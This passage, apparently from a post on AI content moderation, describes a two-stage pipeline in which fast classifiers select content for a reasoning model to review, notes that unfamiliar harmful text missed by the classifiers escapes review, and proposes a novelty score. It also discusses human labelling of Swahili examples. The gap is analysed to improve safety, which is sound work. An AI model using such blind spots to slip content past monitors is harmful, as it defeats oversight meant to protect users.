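Having a model reason about a policy also takes too much computing power to do for all content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that, in areas such as biology and self-harm, the company first uses small, fast classifiers to select relevant content and then has a reasoning model review it. If the classifiers miss unfamiliar harmful text, the reasoning model won't review it. A novelty score could select some of that text for review.

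Human reviewers can supply labels where no policy or model is reliable, but they need to understand the text. The 20 Swahili examples in MOOD were translations of conversations already labelled safe, but an operator with 20 real Swahili conversations would need someone who reads Swahili well to label them.
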